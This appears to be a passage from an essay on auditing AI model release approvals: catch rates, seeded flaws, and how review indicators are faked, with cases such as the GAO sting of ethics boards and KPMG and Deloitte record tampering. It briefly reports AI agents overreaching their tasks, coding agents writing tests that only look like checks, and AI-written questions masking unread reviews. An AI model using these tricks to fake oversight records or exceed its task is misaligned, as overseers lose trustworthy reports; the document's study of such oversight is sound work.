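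Researchers found this problem in AI systems that check AI-written medical notes for omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports on tests of five kinds of remedy, including rewording the instructions and taking several votes. Each changed how readily the systems rejected a note, but none let them reliably tell good notes from bad ones.

The best threshold for stopping a release depends on the flaw rate and on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose that missing a flaw is ten times as bad as stopping a sound release. With a flaw rate of 20%, there are four sound submissions for every flawed one, so the reviewer should stop a release if the evidence is at least 0.4 times as likely to appear in a flawed submission as in a sound one (4 ÷ 10). With a flaw rate of 5%, the threshold rises to 1.9 (19 ÷ 10). A sensible reviewer therefore requires stronger evidence to stop a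 release when flaws are rare, which may partly explain a low stop rate.

The formulas don't work on the invented log, because *z* is infinite for a rate of 0%. The usual correction adds half a case to the number stopped and one to the total. Suppose 4 of the 24 submissions had a flaw and the approver approved everything. The corrected catch rate is 0.5/5, or 10%, and the corrected false-alarm rate is 0.5/21, or 2.4%. The approver's ability is then 0.7, even though they may never have opened a file. This result arises only because there were fewer flawed submissions than sound ones, so an auditor shouldn't calculate *d′* from so few cases.

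### Comparing reviewers

Comparing how often each approver stops a release can mislead a developer if the approvers review different kinds of submission. For example, two approvers might each review 12 submissions and catch 80% of flaws. One handles minor updates, with a flaw rate of 5%, and has a 61% chance of stopping nothing. The other handles new models, with a flaw rate of 30%, and has a 4% chance of stopping nothing, so the first could easily look lax by comparison.

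Random assignment removes this difference on average. The reviewers in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019) were radiologists in American veterans' hospitals, where emergency patients were assigned almost at random. The study used 5.5 million chest X-rays and counted a case of pneumonia as missed if a patient went home without a diagnosis and received one within the next ten days.

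The radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. If the radiologists had differed only in how readily they diagnosed it, those who diagnosed it more often would have missed fewer. Chan and colleagues concluded that the radiologists differed considerably in skill, and that the less skilled ones diagnosed more patients because they were less sure who was ill. They estimated that skill explained 39% of the variation in decisions and 78% of the variation in outcomes.

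An approver who stops many releases may likewise be unsure of their judgement, and requiring every approver to meet the same stop rate could make matters worse. In the study, the more skilled radiologists tended to write shorter reports but spend longer on them, which is a reason not to reward approvers for long comments.

Few developers could assign release reviews at random, because a cybersecurity specialist should review cybersecurity risks. They could more easily randomise who gives a second opinion, but each person would still have few cases. If three approvers shared the 24 reviews equally and the flaw rate was 20%, an approver who catches 80% of flaws would have a 25% chance of approving all eight of their cases. One who catches 40% would have a 51% chance, so a run of eight approvals can hardly distinguish them.

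Medical researchers face the same limit. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* estimates the ability of six examiners, with scores from 0.83 to 2.52. The best examiner clearly did better than the worst, but the 95% confidence interval for the worst runs from 0.39 to 1.34, so the ranking of the weaker examiners is uncertain. A small developer would do better to pool its approvers' records and assess the process as a whole.

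### When flaws are rare

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Evans and colleagues found a similar difference among experts. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work, where about 1% of cases then had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of the 14 radiologists read just those 100 cases in a laboratory, so half the cases had cancer, and they missed 12% of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work, so those seven were visible.

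The comparison isn't perfect, because the radiologists knew in the laboratory that they were in a study. They also had somewhat more false alarms in the laboratory than in the hospital (27% compared with 20%), though that difference could be chance. Converting these rates with the formulas gives a more lenient threshold in the hospital (0.16 compared with −0.28), but also lower ability (1.37 compared with 1.79). Rarity may therefore not explain the whole difference.

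In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to detect targets showed no reliable change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects and more than half of the eligible results lacked the necessary data. They found no clear difference between professionals and novices.

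Some experiments show the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), 84 students played the role of ethics reviewers and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. For half of the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. Those students became stricter and began to reject ambiguous proposals of a kind they had previously approved.

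Feedback seems to explain much of the disagreement. In a large online experiment with images of skin lesions, *How one block of trials influences the next* found that rarity made people more lenient when they were told after each answer whether it was right. Without feedback, the effect disappeared or reversed slightly. The analysis by Caruso and colleagues also found larger shifts with feedback after every answer.

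It's unclear which effect applies to release approvers. They rarely learn for certain whether an approval was right, which makes their work more like the experiments without feedback. But after most launches nothing visibly goes wrong, and an approver could take this as confirmation even if the model had a flaw nobody noticed. The experimental tasks were also very different from release review. Most involved quick searches of images, the ethics proposals averaged 25 words, and none of the experiments measured how someone reviews a 90,000-word submission.

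AI reviewers can also check less when they expect few errors. Lijo had an AI system check nine figures in each of a series of AI-written business briefs. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. With the correct error rate, it let none through. The experiment tested only one AI model as the reviewer, but it suggests that a developer could make a review worse by telling the reviewer that a team's submissions are always excellent.

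Adding more reviewers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed how students identified images of cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1% of them on average, and a majority vote of seven people missed even more. Majority voting helps only if each person is right more than half the time, and the students shared a tendency to answer "not cancerous".

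A committee could instead let any one member stop a release. This would catch more flaws but also stop more sound submissions. The gain depends on whether members miss different flaws. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested AI systems on psychology papers with 100 planted errors. The best system found 71, and all of them together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information. He didn't measure false alarms, which would also accumulate as systems were combined.

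If rarity makes approvers more lenient, the invented log is even harder to interpret. Suppose the catch rate falls from 80% to 60% when only 5% of submissions have a flaw. The chance that a substantive review approves all 24 submissions then rises from 38% to 48%, so the log is only about twice as likely under a rubber stamp as under a substantive review.

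## Testing a review with flaws whose answer is known

The invented log is hard to interpret mainly because nobody knows how many of its 24 submissions had a disqualifying flaw. A developer can avoid this problem by testing its approvers with seeded flaws, which are faults put into a submission on purpose, so that the right decision is known before the review begins. If an approver stops eight of ten submissions with a seeded flaw, the measured catch rate is 80%, however common flaws are in ordinary submissions.

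The test also needs sound submissions, because an approver who refused everything would catch every seeded flaw. Ordinary submissions will do if independent experts have looked for disqualifying flaws and found none.

### Running a test

Someone who takes no part in the review should act as custodian of the test and keep a dated record of every change. The custodian has five jobs:

1. Choose a realistic flaw. Past incidents are a good source, and so are faults that teams repaired in earlier drafts, such as a password-theft test that used the wrong version of the model. Two experts with plenty of time should confirm that a reader could find the flaw and that the developer's rules require a stop.
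2. Insert the flaw without the reviewers' knowledge. Related passages have to match, since a figure that contradicts the summary may be easier to spot than the original mistake was. Some flaws should be omissions, which can be especially hard to notice.
3. Write down in advance what counts as a catch. A sensible rule is that the approver must identify the flaw and hold the release until the team has repaired it.
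4. Make sure that nothing flawed goes out. An approval of the altered submission should be void, so that the approver has to decide again on the genuine one before the launch.
5. Debrief the approver soon after the decision, and label the altered copy so that nobody relies on it later.

If the approver asks a question, such as whether the password-theft test used the release version, the custodian should give the answer that would be true if the flaw were real. The approver still has to act on that answer.

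### How much ten tests reveal

Eight catches out of ten is a fairly vague result. The approver might miss more than half of such flaws or hardly any, and many more tests are necessary to narrow the range:

| Seeded flaws caught | 95% confidence interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% |
| 32 of 40 | 64% to 91% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |

Ten tests are better at ruling out a rubber stamp. Suppose the same approver stopped eight of the ten flawed submissions and one of ten sound ones. If the flaws did not affect the decisions, at least eight of the nine stops would fall on flawed submissions only about 0.3% of the time.

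Many developers release too few models even for this. Planting flaws in a quarter of the 24 reviews in the log would give six results, and five catches out of six are compatible with any catch rate from 36% to nearly 100%. Three misses in a row, though, would already be strong evidence of a poor review. To get more results, the developer could pool those of all its approvers or add practice submissions. It could also put several flaws into one submission, but five flaws in one file give much less evidence than five separate tests, because an approver who never opens the file will miss them all.

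### The medical device that didn't exist

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested ethics review boards this way between January 2008 and March 2009. These boards decide whether researchers may try drugs and devices on people. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how investigators invented a company, a researcher and a gel that was supposed to help women heal after surgery. The gel matched several of the regulator's examples of a device with significant risk.

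The investigators sent a trial plan to three private boards, which they picked because the initial paperwork looked less burdensome than elsewhere. They forged the researcher's CV and medical licence, mentioned animal studies that had never taken place, and told one board that the FDA had already cleared the gel for sale.

That board approved the trial by seven votes to none. It had asked for one main change, a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand. In its minutes, the board called the gel "probably very safe" and accepted the supposed clearance as a reason to skip the risk assessment. The other two boards asked for so much more that the investigators withdrew. One wanted the results of the animal studies, and a member of the other called the plan the riskiest he had ever seen there.

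The approving board was Coast IRB, a Colorado company, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), the transcript of a March 2009 hearing. Researchers would have poured a litre of the gel into each patient's abdomen, and the plan didn't identify 97.5% of the gel's contents. Coast's chair voted for the trial without reading the full plan. The doctor who reviewed it for the board raised a specific, easily checked question, whether the FDA had cleared the gel, but told his colleagues that he would recommend approval even if it hadn't.

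Coast's record could therefore have looked respectable to an auditor. It included a full board meeting, a pertinent question, a condition due before the trial and a revised document.

Coast's earlier decisions were more suspicious. In documents Coast supplied, a member of the committee counted 356 approvals and no refusals over five years, with one dissent among 2,492 individual votes. If only 1% of those plans had a disqualifying flaw, a board that caught 80% of flawed plans would approve all 356 about 6% of the time. If 5% were flawed, the chance would be about one in two million. Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, disputed the count and believed that Coast had refused some plans, but he couldn't say how many. The approvals may also include plans that Coast approved only after asking for substantial changes, as the surveillance court's approvals did.

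The test shows why the custodian has to define a catch in advance. Two of the three boards objected to the danger to patients, but none questioned the forged CV or licence, even though the licence was 19 years old and the state requires doctors to renew theirs every two years. The catch rate was therefore two out of three for the danger to patients and zero out of three for the credentials.

Coast also denied that the gel was dangerous and produced an expert's report written the day before the hearing. The GAO had not checked the other boards' claims about the health risk. The missing safety data and the false clearance are harder to dispute, so they are better flaws to use in a test.

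Dueber objected that the GAO had tested only three boards. That is a fair objection to any general conclusion about ethics boards, and a single approval can't show how often Coast catches flaws. How the board reached its decision is more damning than the approval itself.

### Threats projected into luggage

Airports can collect far more results. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, and the software then shows the security officer whether they caught it. The bag contains no such threat, so missing the added image does no harm. The idea predates airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a 1964 discussion of people who monitored radar screens or inspected factory goods.

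Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues note that many airports use threat image projection to measure how well officers detect threats. In the UK, it is a regulated part of cabin baggage screening, according to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*.

Projection might also improve detection. Real bombs are so rare that officers could stop expecting them, and projected ones make threats more common and give officers regular feedback. QinetiQ lists better motivation and vigilance among the benefits, but the company helps run the British system. Experiments on rare targets make the reasoning plausible, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison of how many real or realistic threats officers detect with and without projection.

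Some projected images look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that this could undermine the method, and tested how such defects affected security officers in a simulated screening task. An officer may respond to an odd edge around a projected gun rather than to the gun itself. An approver could similarly recognise a seeded paragraph by its style, which would make the measured catch rate too high.

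Lijo cites another 2026 paper's warning that seeded errors can exaggerate how well reviewers detect real ones. He had planned to compare the two in his experiment on business briefs, but the AI system that drafted them made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. A developer comparing its seeded flaws with natural ones could easily have the same problem.

Even at airports, judging one screener takes a lot of data. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining many results and using a large, representative library of threats. How hard a threat is to spot depends on its angle, what covers it and how cluttered the bag is. Similarly, two approvers who each face three seeded flaws could get different scores just because one had harder flaws.

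### Permission requests from AI agents

An AI agent that handles someone's email and payments may ask permission before it acts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how people respond when some of those requests go beyond the task. The 113 American participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated agent through one day of errands and travel. The agent attempted the same 18 actions for everyone, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

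One group decided on every action. In another, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and left the other ten, including all seven that overreached, for the group to decide. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

| | Decided on everything | Model screened first | Set own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
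| Overreaching requests shown | 238 | 308 | 199 |
| Approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Approved, leaving out one phone call | 32% | 40% | 61% |

The last row excludes a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had requested the call, but 84% to 100% of those asked approved it, and many people would probably be glad of it. If reasonable reviewers might accept a seeded flaw, counting it as a miss makes them look worse than they are.

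The 67% doesn't prove that writing rules makes people careless, because participants in that group saw only the requests for which they had chosen "ask". Yan also added participants to that group after the initial random assignment, though the main result was similar without them.

Participants who decided on everything blocked about 60% of the overreaching actions and 6% of the necessary ones. That difference of 54 percentage points shows they were far from rubber-stamping, even though they let through about 40% of the actions they should have stopped. Participants in all three groups felt they had a lot of control, so asking approvers how thorough they are would be a poor substitute for testing them.

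These percentages don't apply to release approvals. The participants who decided on every action spent an average of about eight seconds on each, reading a short description that stated what the agent wanted to do. A release approver has to find the problem in a long technical document, but has hours or days and can ask colleagues. The participants also had no real money or data at stake, and more than a third of the actions overreached. The method does carry over to release approvals, because a researcher can give every approver the same cases and decide beforehand which ones they should stop.

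### Checking the other indicators

A developer could find out which of the easier-to-collect indicators to trust by comparing them with the results of its seeded-flaw tests, much as Dissanayake and colleagues did in their coding experiment. Suppose approvers caught 30 of 40 seeded flaws, and the implied reading speed was above 650 words a minute in six of those 30 reviews and in seven of the ten where they missed the flaw. High speed would be 3.5 times as common among the misses (70% compared with 20%). Without such tests, an auditor has to guess ratios like this one, although missing one flaw doesn't make a review a rubber stamp.

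In August 2026, the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute recommended tracking several indicators together for people who approve AI agents' actions: the time spent on each item, the override rate (how often the reviewer rejects what the system proposes) and the share of seeded errors caught (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, 2026). It also suggested monitoring approvals per hour and the age of the queue, and giving reviewers less work if the load exceeds a set limit.

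The combination is more informative than any one of these figures:

| Time per item | Override rate | Seeded errors caught | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Low | Most | An efficient reviewer and few real errors |
| Short | Low | Few | The reviewer hardly reads the items |
| Long | Low | Few | The reviewer is diligent but lacks the expertise |
| Long | High | Few | The reviewer objects to the wrong things |

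Without the seeded errors, nobody could tell the efficient reviewer from the one who hardly reads. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes a related check, comparing how often an operator overrides a system with the system's measured error rate. An operator who never overrides a system known to make mistakes is not reviewing it. This check is harder to use for releases because the error rate is the share of submissions that are flawed, which is unknown.

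### Rereading old submissions and following up incidents

A developer that doesn't want to plant flaws can ask independent experts to reread past submissions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which a human agreed with an AI system. Similar audits had already revealed mistakes at Coast before the GAO's test. Dueber testified that Coast had audited 50 to 60 trial plans in three years and overturned some of the original approvals.

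To estimate a catch rate, the experts need each submission as the reviewers first received it, including those that the review stopped. If the experts find eight disqualifying flaws and the original review stopped releases because of four of them, the estimated catch rate is 50%. This method has the considerable advantage of using real flaws, but the experts may overlook the same difficult flaws as the approver did, which would make the estimate too high.

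Reid and colleagues describe a way to combine rereading with testing. Experts first take as much time as they need to settle the right answer for a past case. The developer then gives the case to reviewers under their normal workload. For releases, this would require reviewers who don't remember the case.

Following up incidents after launch requires no deception and can reveal flaws that no tester would have thought of, but it is a slow and incomplete way to judge approvers. Public incident databases contain only harms that have become public, as Reid and colleagues point out, and companies worried about their reputation tend not to report the rest. An article in Applied Clinical Trials defended Coast by saying that no patient in a trial it had reviewed had ever suffered serious physical harm. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that Coast would have stopped a dangerous trial. Coast planned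 to review the fictitious trial again six months after approving it, and Dueber said that until then Coast might not have known whether any patients had received the gel.

Seeded flaws are the best of the three for measuring a catch rate, because the tester knows which ones the approver missed. Rereading a few old submissions each year would show whether the seeded flaws resemble real ones. Incidents can supply ideas for new tests.

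### Cost and trust

An approver reading 238 words a minute would need 63 hours to read ten practice submissions of 90,000 words each, and experts would need even longer to prepare convincing flaws. Altering submissions that the approver has to read anyway takes less work, but the approver must then make a second decision on the genuine version, which uses some of the time before launch. A developer could begin with a few flaws in the sections where a mistake would do the most harm.

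Approvers may also resent the deception. Dueber complained that the government had "hoodwinked" his company, and the article in Applied Clinical Trials accused the GAO of fraud. Dueber said that Coast had followed the regulations, which did not require it to verify a doctor's licence or an FDA clearance. But after Congress wrote to the company, its staff took only three or four hours to discover that the doctor, the clearance and the sponsor were fake.

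*IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors* (Koustas, 2009) reported that Coast agreed in April 2009 to stop reviewing new studies under the FDA's jurisdiction. Coast then announced that it would close. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* describes other boards wondering whether their own checks were good enough. The test may have made those boards more careful, but an AI developer's staff are unlikely to cooperate for long with a programme that could end their careers for missing one flaw.

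Routine tests are probably easier to accept. *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)* (2026) describes mixing questions with known answers into the exam questions that reviewers check. Reviewers who pass everything may get more training. A release approver could agree to occasional tests without knowing when they will happen, just as airport security officers know that some of the bombs they see on their screens are fake.

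Approvers who expect seeded flaws may read more carefully, as Lijo's AI reviewer checked more when it expected more errors. The extra care also benefits real submissions while the tests continue, but the measured catch rate may no longer apply once they stop.

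## How the indicators can be gamed

Approvers who know their reviews are being measured may read more carefully, but they may also learn to leave the traces an auditor looks for without reviewing any better.

In a 1976 paper, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it should monitor. His evidence was mostly anecdotal, as he admitted. A school programme in Texarkana paid contractors by how much their pupils' test scores improved, and the contractors taught the answers to questions from the final test. Where officials judged the police by the share of crimes they solved, a burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, possibly including some he hadn't committed.

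At a conference in Sydney in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked about monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody tries to use it for control. He restates the idea in *The ECB and the Conduct of Monetary Policy* (Goodhart 2006). He meant it as a joke, but it describes a real danger for release reviews. Specific questions may indicate a careful review today because approvers have little other reason to write them. If a developer starts to reward approvers for specific questions, those questions may no longer indicate a careful review.

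An indicator can become misleading in several ways, which call for different responses:

- **Somebody falsifies the record.** An approver signs on Thursday and dates the signature Monday.
- **Somebody does what the indicator measures, but not for its purpose.** An approver opens the submission and goes to lunch.
- **A team changes its process in good faith, and the measure changes too.** Suppose a developer moves raw test logs out of its submissions, which shrink from 90,000 words to 30,000. An approver who still spends 90 minutes now has an implied reading speed of 333 words a minute instead of 1,000.

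Falsification is a disciplinary matter. After a good-faith change, the auditor only needs to stop comparing new reviews with old ones. It is harder to deal with an approver who completes the review steps without really evaluating the release, because that approver may not have broken any rule.

### Cheap imitations

Each indicator has an imitation that takes much less effort than a substantive review, but most imitations leave traces of their own.

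| Indicator | Cheap imitation | Trace it may leave |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time | Leave the file open overnight | No scrolling, and other meetings in the approver's calendar |
| Conditions and rejections | Require something the team had already planned, or reject over a formality and approve the next day | An older entry in the team's task list, or two almost identical versions |
| Questions | Ask the same questions about every model, or paste in questions from an AI system | Repeated wording, several questions posted within a minute, or an approval before anyone has answered |
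| Changes | Leave small faults in the submission for the approver to correct | An earlier draft without the fault |
| Slack | Sign a provisional approval weeks early | Later test results that the approver never opened |
| Seeded flaws caught | Find out which submission contains the flaw | Good results in tests, but many misses when experts reread other submissions |

If the approver in Review 17 had opened the file at 17:00 on Monday and gone home, the log would show 22.5 hours of access by the time of the approval. The implied reading speed would be 67 words a minute, which would look like very careful reading. An auditor should therefore question very low speeds as well as very high ones.

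Conditions due after launch are the easiest to fake. The invented log would already satisfy a rule requiring conditions on a fifth of approvals, even though none of those conditions delayed a launch. Rejections are harder to fake, but not much harder if the team can change only the title page and get approval the next morning.

A team can plant small errors for the approver to find, hoping that someone who has corrected three figures will feel they have done their job. One error proves little, because people also make honest mistakes while finishing a document. A series of them is more suspicious, especially if the approver's corrections never affect the analysis or the safeguards.

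An early provisional approval makes the slack look longer than it is if nobody confirms the decision just before launch. Suppose the approver signs on 1 June for a launch on 22 June, and the cybersecurity tests end on 20 June. The log shows three weeks of slack, but a team that fails those tests has only two days left before launch.

A case in accounting closely parallels a warning about a seeded test. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors in the US, inspects a selection of each large firm's audits. In 2016, KPMG staff obtained the PCAOB's confidential list of audits to inspect and secretly revised the working papers (the auditors' record of what they checked). KPMG's inspection results improved substantially, according to an order by the SEC, the US securities regulator. The Department of Justice reported that in some cases staff added work nobody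 had done during the original audit. KPMG staff obtained a list again in 2017, but colleagues found out and reported them before they could change the papers. KPMG agreed to pay $50 million in a settlement that also covered cheating in training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019).

KPMG's better inspection results didn't measure the quality of its audits that weren't on the leaked list of planned inspections. Similarly, a developer shouldn't put much trust in a high catch rate if the approvers could open the folder containing the custodian's plans for planting flaws.

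### Records that turned out to be false

Until November 2016, Deloitte's audit software in Canada let auditors choose the date of their sign-off on a working paper. After an update made the software take the date from the user's computer, some auditors changed the computer's clock. The *Settlement Agreement* between Deloitte and CPA Ontario, the province's accounting body, describes 930 backdated sign-offs in 39 audits. At least 35 people took part, including partners responsible for reviewing the quality of other auditors' work. More than half of the backdating happened after Deloitte had issued its opinion on the accounts, which is like signing a release approval after the launch.

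The practice came to light in February 2018, when a partner reported it at an office in another province. Computer logs went back six months at most, so the investigators found most cases by going through about 83,000 emails. They could easily have missed anyone who never mentioned it in an email. The logs also showed only how long a clock had been wrong, which could be a few minutes even if the auditor had just done hours of work on the paper.

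The auditors said they wanted the date to reflect when they did the work, and wanted to avoid writing a note to explain a late signature. Deloitte accepted this and concluded they had "tried to do the right thing but in the wrong way". But CPA Ontario's investigators found that many of the chosen dates were not when the auditors had finished the work. The CPA Ontario agreement included a $900,000 fine, and the PCAOB had already imposed a US$350,000 penalty.

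In a more blatant case, the PCAOB (2022) fined a New York audit partner and his firm $150,000 each. He had added or altered about 80 working papers before an inspection and told inspectors that the required quality reviews had taken place when he knew they hadn't. Compliance Chief 360's *PCAOB Hits Audit Partner with Record $150,000 Penalty* reports that the inspectors noticed modification dates in the firm's software. He kept denying the changes after they pointed out the dates.

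Other auditors have done much the same. The PCAOB (2025) permanently barred one who backdated papers several months after the audits and then gave them to investigators. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* describes another firm whose staff changed their computer clocks when they learned of an inspection. These cases show what people do under pressure to produce a good record, but not how many do it, since nobody counts the alterations that inspectors miss.

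Operators at nuclear plants make regular rounds and note the condition of the equipment. Security doors log who enters, which provides a second record to check those notes against. On 1 March 1992, a supervisor at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire compared the two and found that an operator had marked several areas as satisfactory but had never entered some of them. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 92-30* (1992) reports that checks at the Millstone plant then revealed more unfinished rounds, while random checks at Haddam Neck found none. Oyster Creek discovered its false entries through its own random comparisons of the two records.

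The regulator then had its inspectors look into the problem nationwide. At about 30 sites, at least one log entry disagreed with the door records, according to the NRC's *Verification of Plant Records (Generic Letter 93-03)*, from October 1993. Some of the causes were more mundane than dishonesty:

- Some operators thought their signature meant only that somebody had done the round.
- At several plants, operators who had to do two rounds in a shift were generally thorough on the first and much less so on the second.
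- At one plant, operators couldn't reasonably finish in the time allowed, partly because they had to keep putting on and taking off protective clothing.

An approver may sign a release approval believing that the signature means "the committee has read this" when the committee takes it to mean "I have read this". If the schedule allows 90 minutes for a 90,000-word submission, punishing the approver for skimming won't help.

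The problem recurred between August and October 2016, when at least 13 operators at the Vogtle plant in Georgia recorded rounds they had not completed. The NRC proposed a $145,000 penalty for the plant.

Hospitals provide a more precise comparison between a record and what happened. Surgical teams go through a safety checklist before, during and after an operation, with items such as the patient's allergies and the expected blood loss. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared videos of 45 operations in a Copenhagen operating room with the medical records.

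| | Seen on video | Medical record |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist items completed, on average | 47% | 89% |
| First phase took place | 100% | 100% |
| Second phase took place | 100% | 100% |
| Final phase took place | 80% | 93% |

The records correctly showed that every team went through the first two phases, but they greatly overstated how much the teams covered. A release record could likewise give the correct date of a review meeting but misreport what people discussed.

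Some of the gap may be innocent. The researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so a nurse who silently checked the allergies and ticked the box would appear to have recorded something false. The nurses also didn't tick everything automatically. In 14 of the 45 operations, they marked less than 65% of the first phase's items as complete. But everyone had agreed to the filming, so they may have been more careful than usual.

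### Defences and their costs

The door records worked because the operators didn't control them. Deloitte's software relied on a clock that its users could change, whereas a time stamp from a central server would have been much harder to manipulate. A developer should also keep its logs for longer than six months, since a complaint or an incident may come later. The main drawback is that tracking every page an approver looks at is fairly intrusive, and some approvers may respond by reading on paper, which would make the record less complete. An independent log is also better at exposing false claims than at confirming true ones, because an operator can walk through a door without looking at anything.

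An audit in which someone reads a random sample of the reviews is harder to game than the indicators. If 8 of 24 reviews contain only hollow questions and an auditor reads the questions from six, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the 8 is 94%. If only two reviews are hollow, the chance falls to 45%, so occasional cheating could easily go unnoticed for a year. The auditor also needs enough expertise to tell a good question from one that only sounds good, and people with that expertise are usually busy reviewing releases.

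Checking several indicators together makes a review harder to fake convincingly. An approver who leaves a file open overnight and then posts six questions in a minute has improved two indicators, but the combination looks odd. To fake a consistent record, the approver would have to spread the questions over several hours, refer to different sections and respond to the answers, and it might be easier to do the review. Campbell also expected that using several imperfect measures would help, though he noted that another researcher doubted it. However, a combined judgement is harder to explain to the approver than a single number, and harder for the approver to contest.

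A developer could keep some measures secret so that nobody can aim for them. But secrets leak, as KPMG's inspection list did, and approvers may feel that the company is spying on them. Secrecy also prevents people from learning what the company expects. Deloitte's national office knew that auditors might change their clocks, but decided not to forbid it in case the warning gave people the idea. Some did it anyway, and gave the lack of clear guidance as one of their excuses. A reasonable compromise is to announce which records the company keeps and that it will check some of them, but not which reviews it will check or when.

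The people who measure the indicators also need oversight. In PCAOB inspections of the four largest accounting firms, the share of audits with serious deficiencies fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) estimates the probability of such a fall by chance at 1 in 14,000. The audits may have improved, or the regulator may have become more lenient after the government replaced most of its board and cut its budget. The author suspects leniency but calls any answer speculative because the process is secret. He suggests comparing the draft inspection findings with the published ones. A developer could likewise compare its auditor's draft and final reports, particularly if the auditor works for the executive who wants to launch.

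The easiest defence is to treat an unusual number as a reason to ask questions rather than as a score. Campbell advised researchers to evaluate programmes rather than individuals, partly because people who fear for their careers can sabotage the evaluation. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of research on AI-written software, similarly recommends that no single metric become a performance score for an individual developer. However, if a bad number never has consequences, approvers may ignore the questions too.

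### What quotas would do

Setting a target for an indicator is worse than using it to raise questions. For example, suppose 5 of 100 submissions have a disqualifying flaw, and a good approver stops four of them and no sound ones. If the developer requires a 10% rejection rate, the approver has to stop six more. All six will be sound unless they include the flawed one the approver missed. If all six are sound and each rejection causes a two-week delay, the quota adds 12 weeks of delay in total without improving safety.

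A rejection quota would also make the rejection rate useless as evidence, because an auditor who sees a 10% rate couldn't tell whether the approver rejected releases on their merits or to meet the quota. Teams might even submit a weak model they don't intend to launch, just so the approver can reject it.

Other quotas have similar effects. A minimum of ten questions per review would produce 240 questions in the invented log, which would take the teams 120 hours to answer at half an hour each. Many of the questions would be filler, and an important one could get a hurried answer. A required two-week gap between approval and launch would encourage approvers to sign before the last tests finish, or it would delay models that are ready.

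Minimum times can still be useful if they protect the reviewer. A developer could guarantee every approver at least seven hours for a 90,000-word submission, which is enough to read it at 238 words a minute. If the developer didn't check whether approvers used all of that time, they could finish early when they had already read the draft and refuse to be rushed when they hadn't.

### When AI writes the submission and the questions

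Specific questions used to be good evidence of a substantive review because writing one required someone to read the submission. An AI system can now produce a dozen in seconds, with section numbers and figures, for an approver who hasn't opened the file. The questions may be good, but they no longer show that the approver has understood the problem or would act on the answer.

Gaming can greatly change an auditor's conclusions. Suppose 10% of approvals are rubber stamps, and a specific question appears in 5% of those and 50% of substantive reviews. Finding such a question lowers the probability of a rubber stamp from 10% to about 1%. If approvers who don't read what they approve start using AI to write questions, and 45% of rubber stamps then contain one, finding one lowers the probability only to about 9%.

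An AI-written review could describe every safeguard in detail without establishing whether any of them works. Bhati describes a 2026 study that found a similar problem with software tests. Coding agents wrote tests about as often when they failed a task as when they solved it, so the number of tests was a poor indicator of whether the code worked. Many of the tests only displayed what the code did instead of checking it against a requirement.

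AI-written submissions weaken other indicators. A long, well-organised document no longer suggests that the team spent weeks thinking about the risks, and the amount of material can grow faster than the time available to review it. Bhati cites another study, of more than 100,000 software developers, in which autonomous agents increased the number of code changes by 180% but releases by only 30%. Bhati attributes the difference to review, testing and other steps that didn't speed up as much.

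If one model writes a submission and another approves it, Bhati asks, what independent evidence remains? The two models might overlook the same flaw, especially if both rely on the team's own account of its tests. The most trustworthy evidence is therefore likely to come from outside the text:

- The test system recorded a new run after the approver's question, with the release version of the model.
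- The filter really does cover free accounts on the day of the launch.
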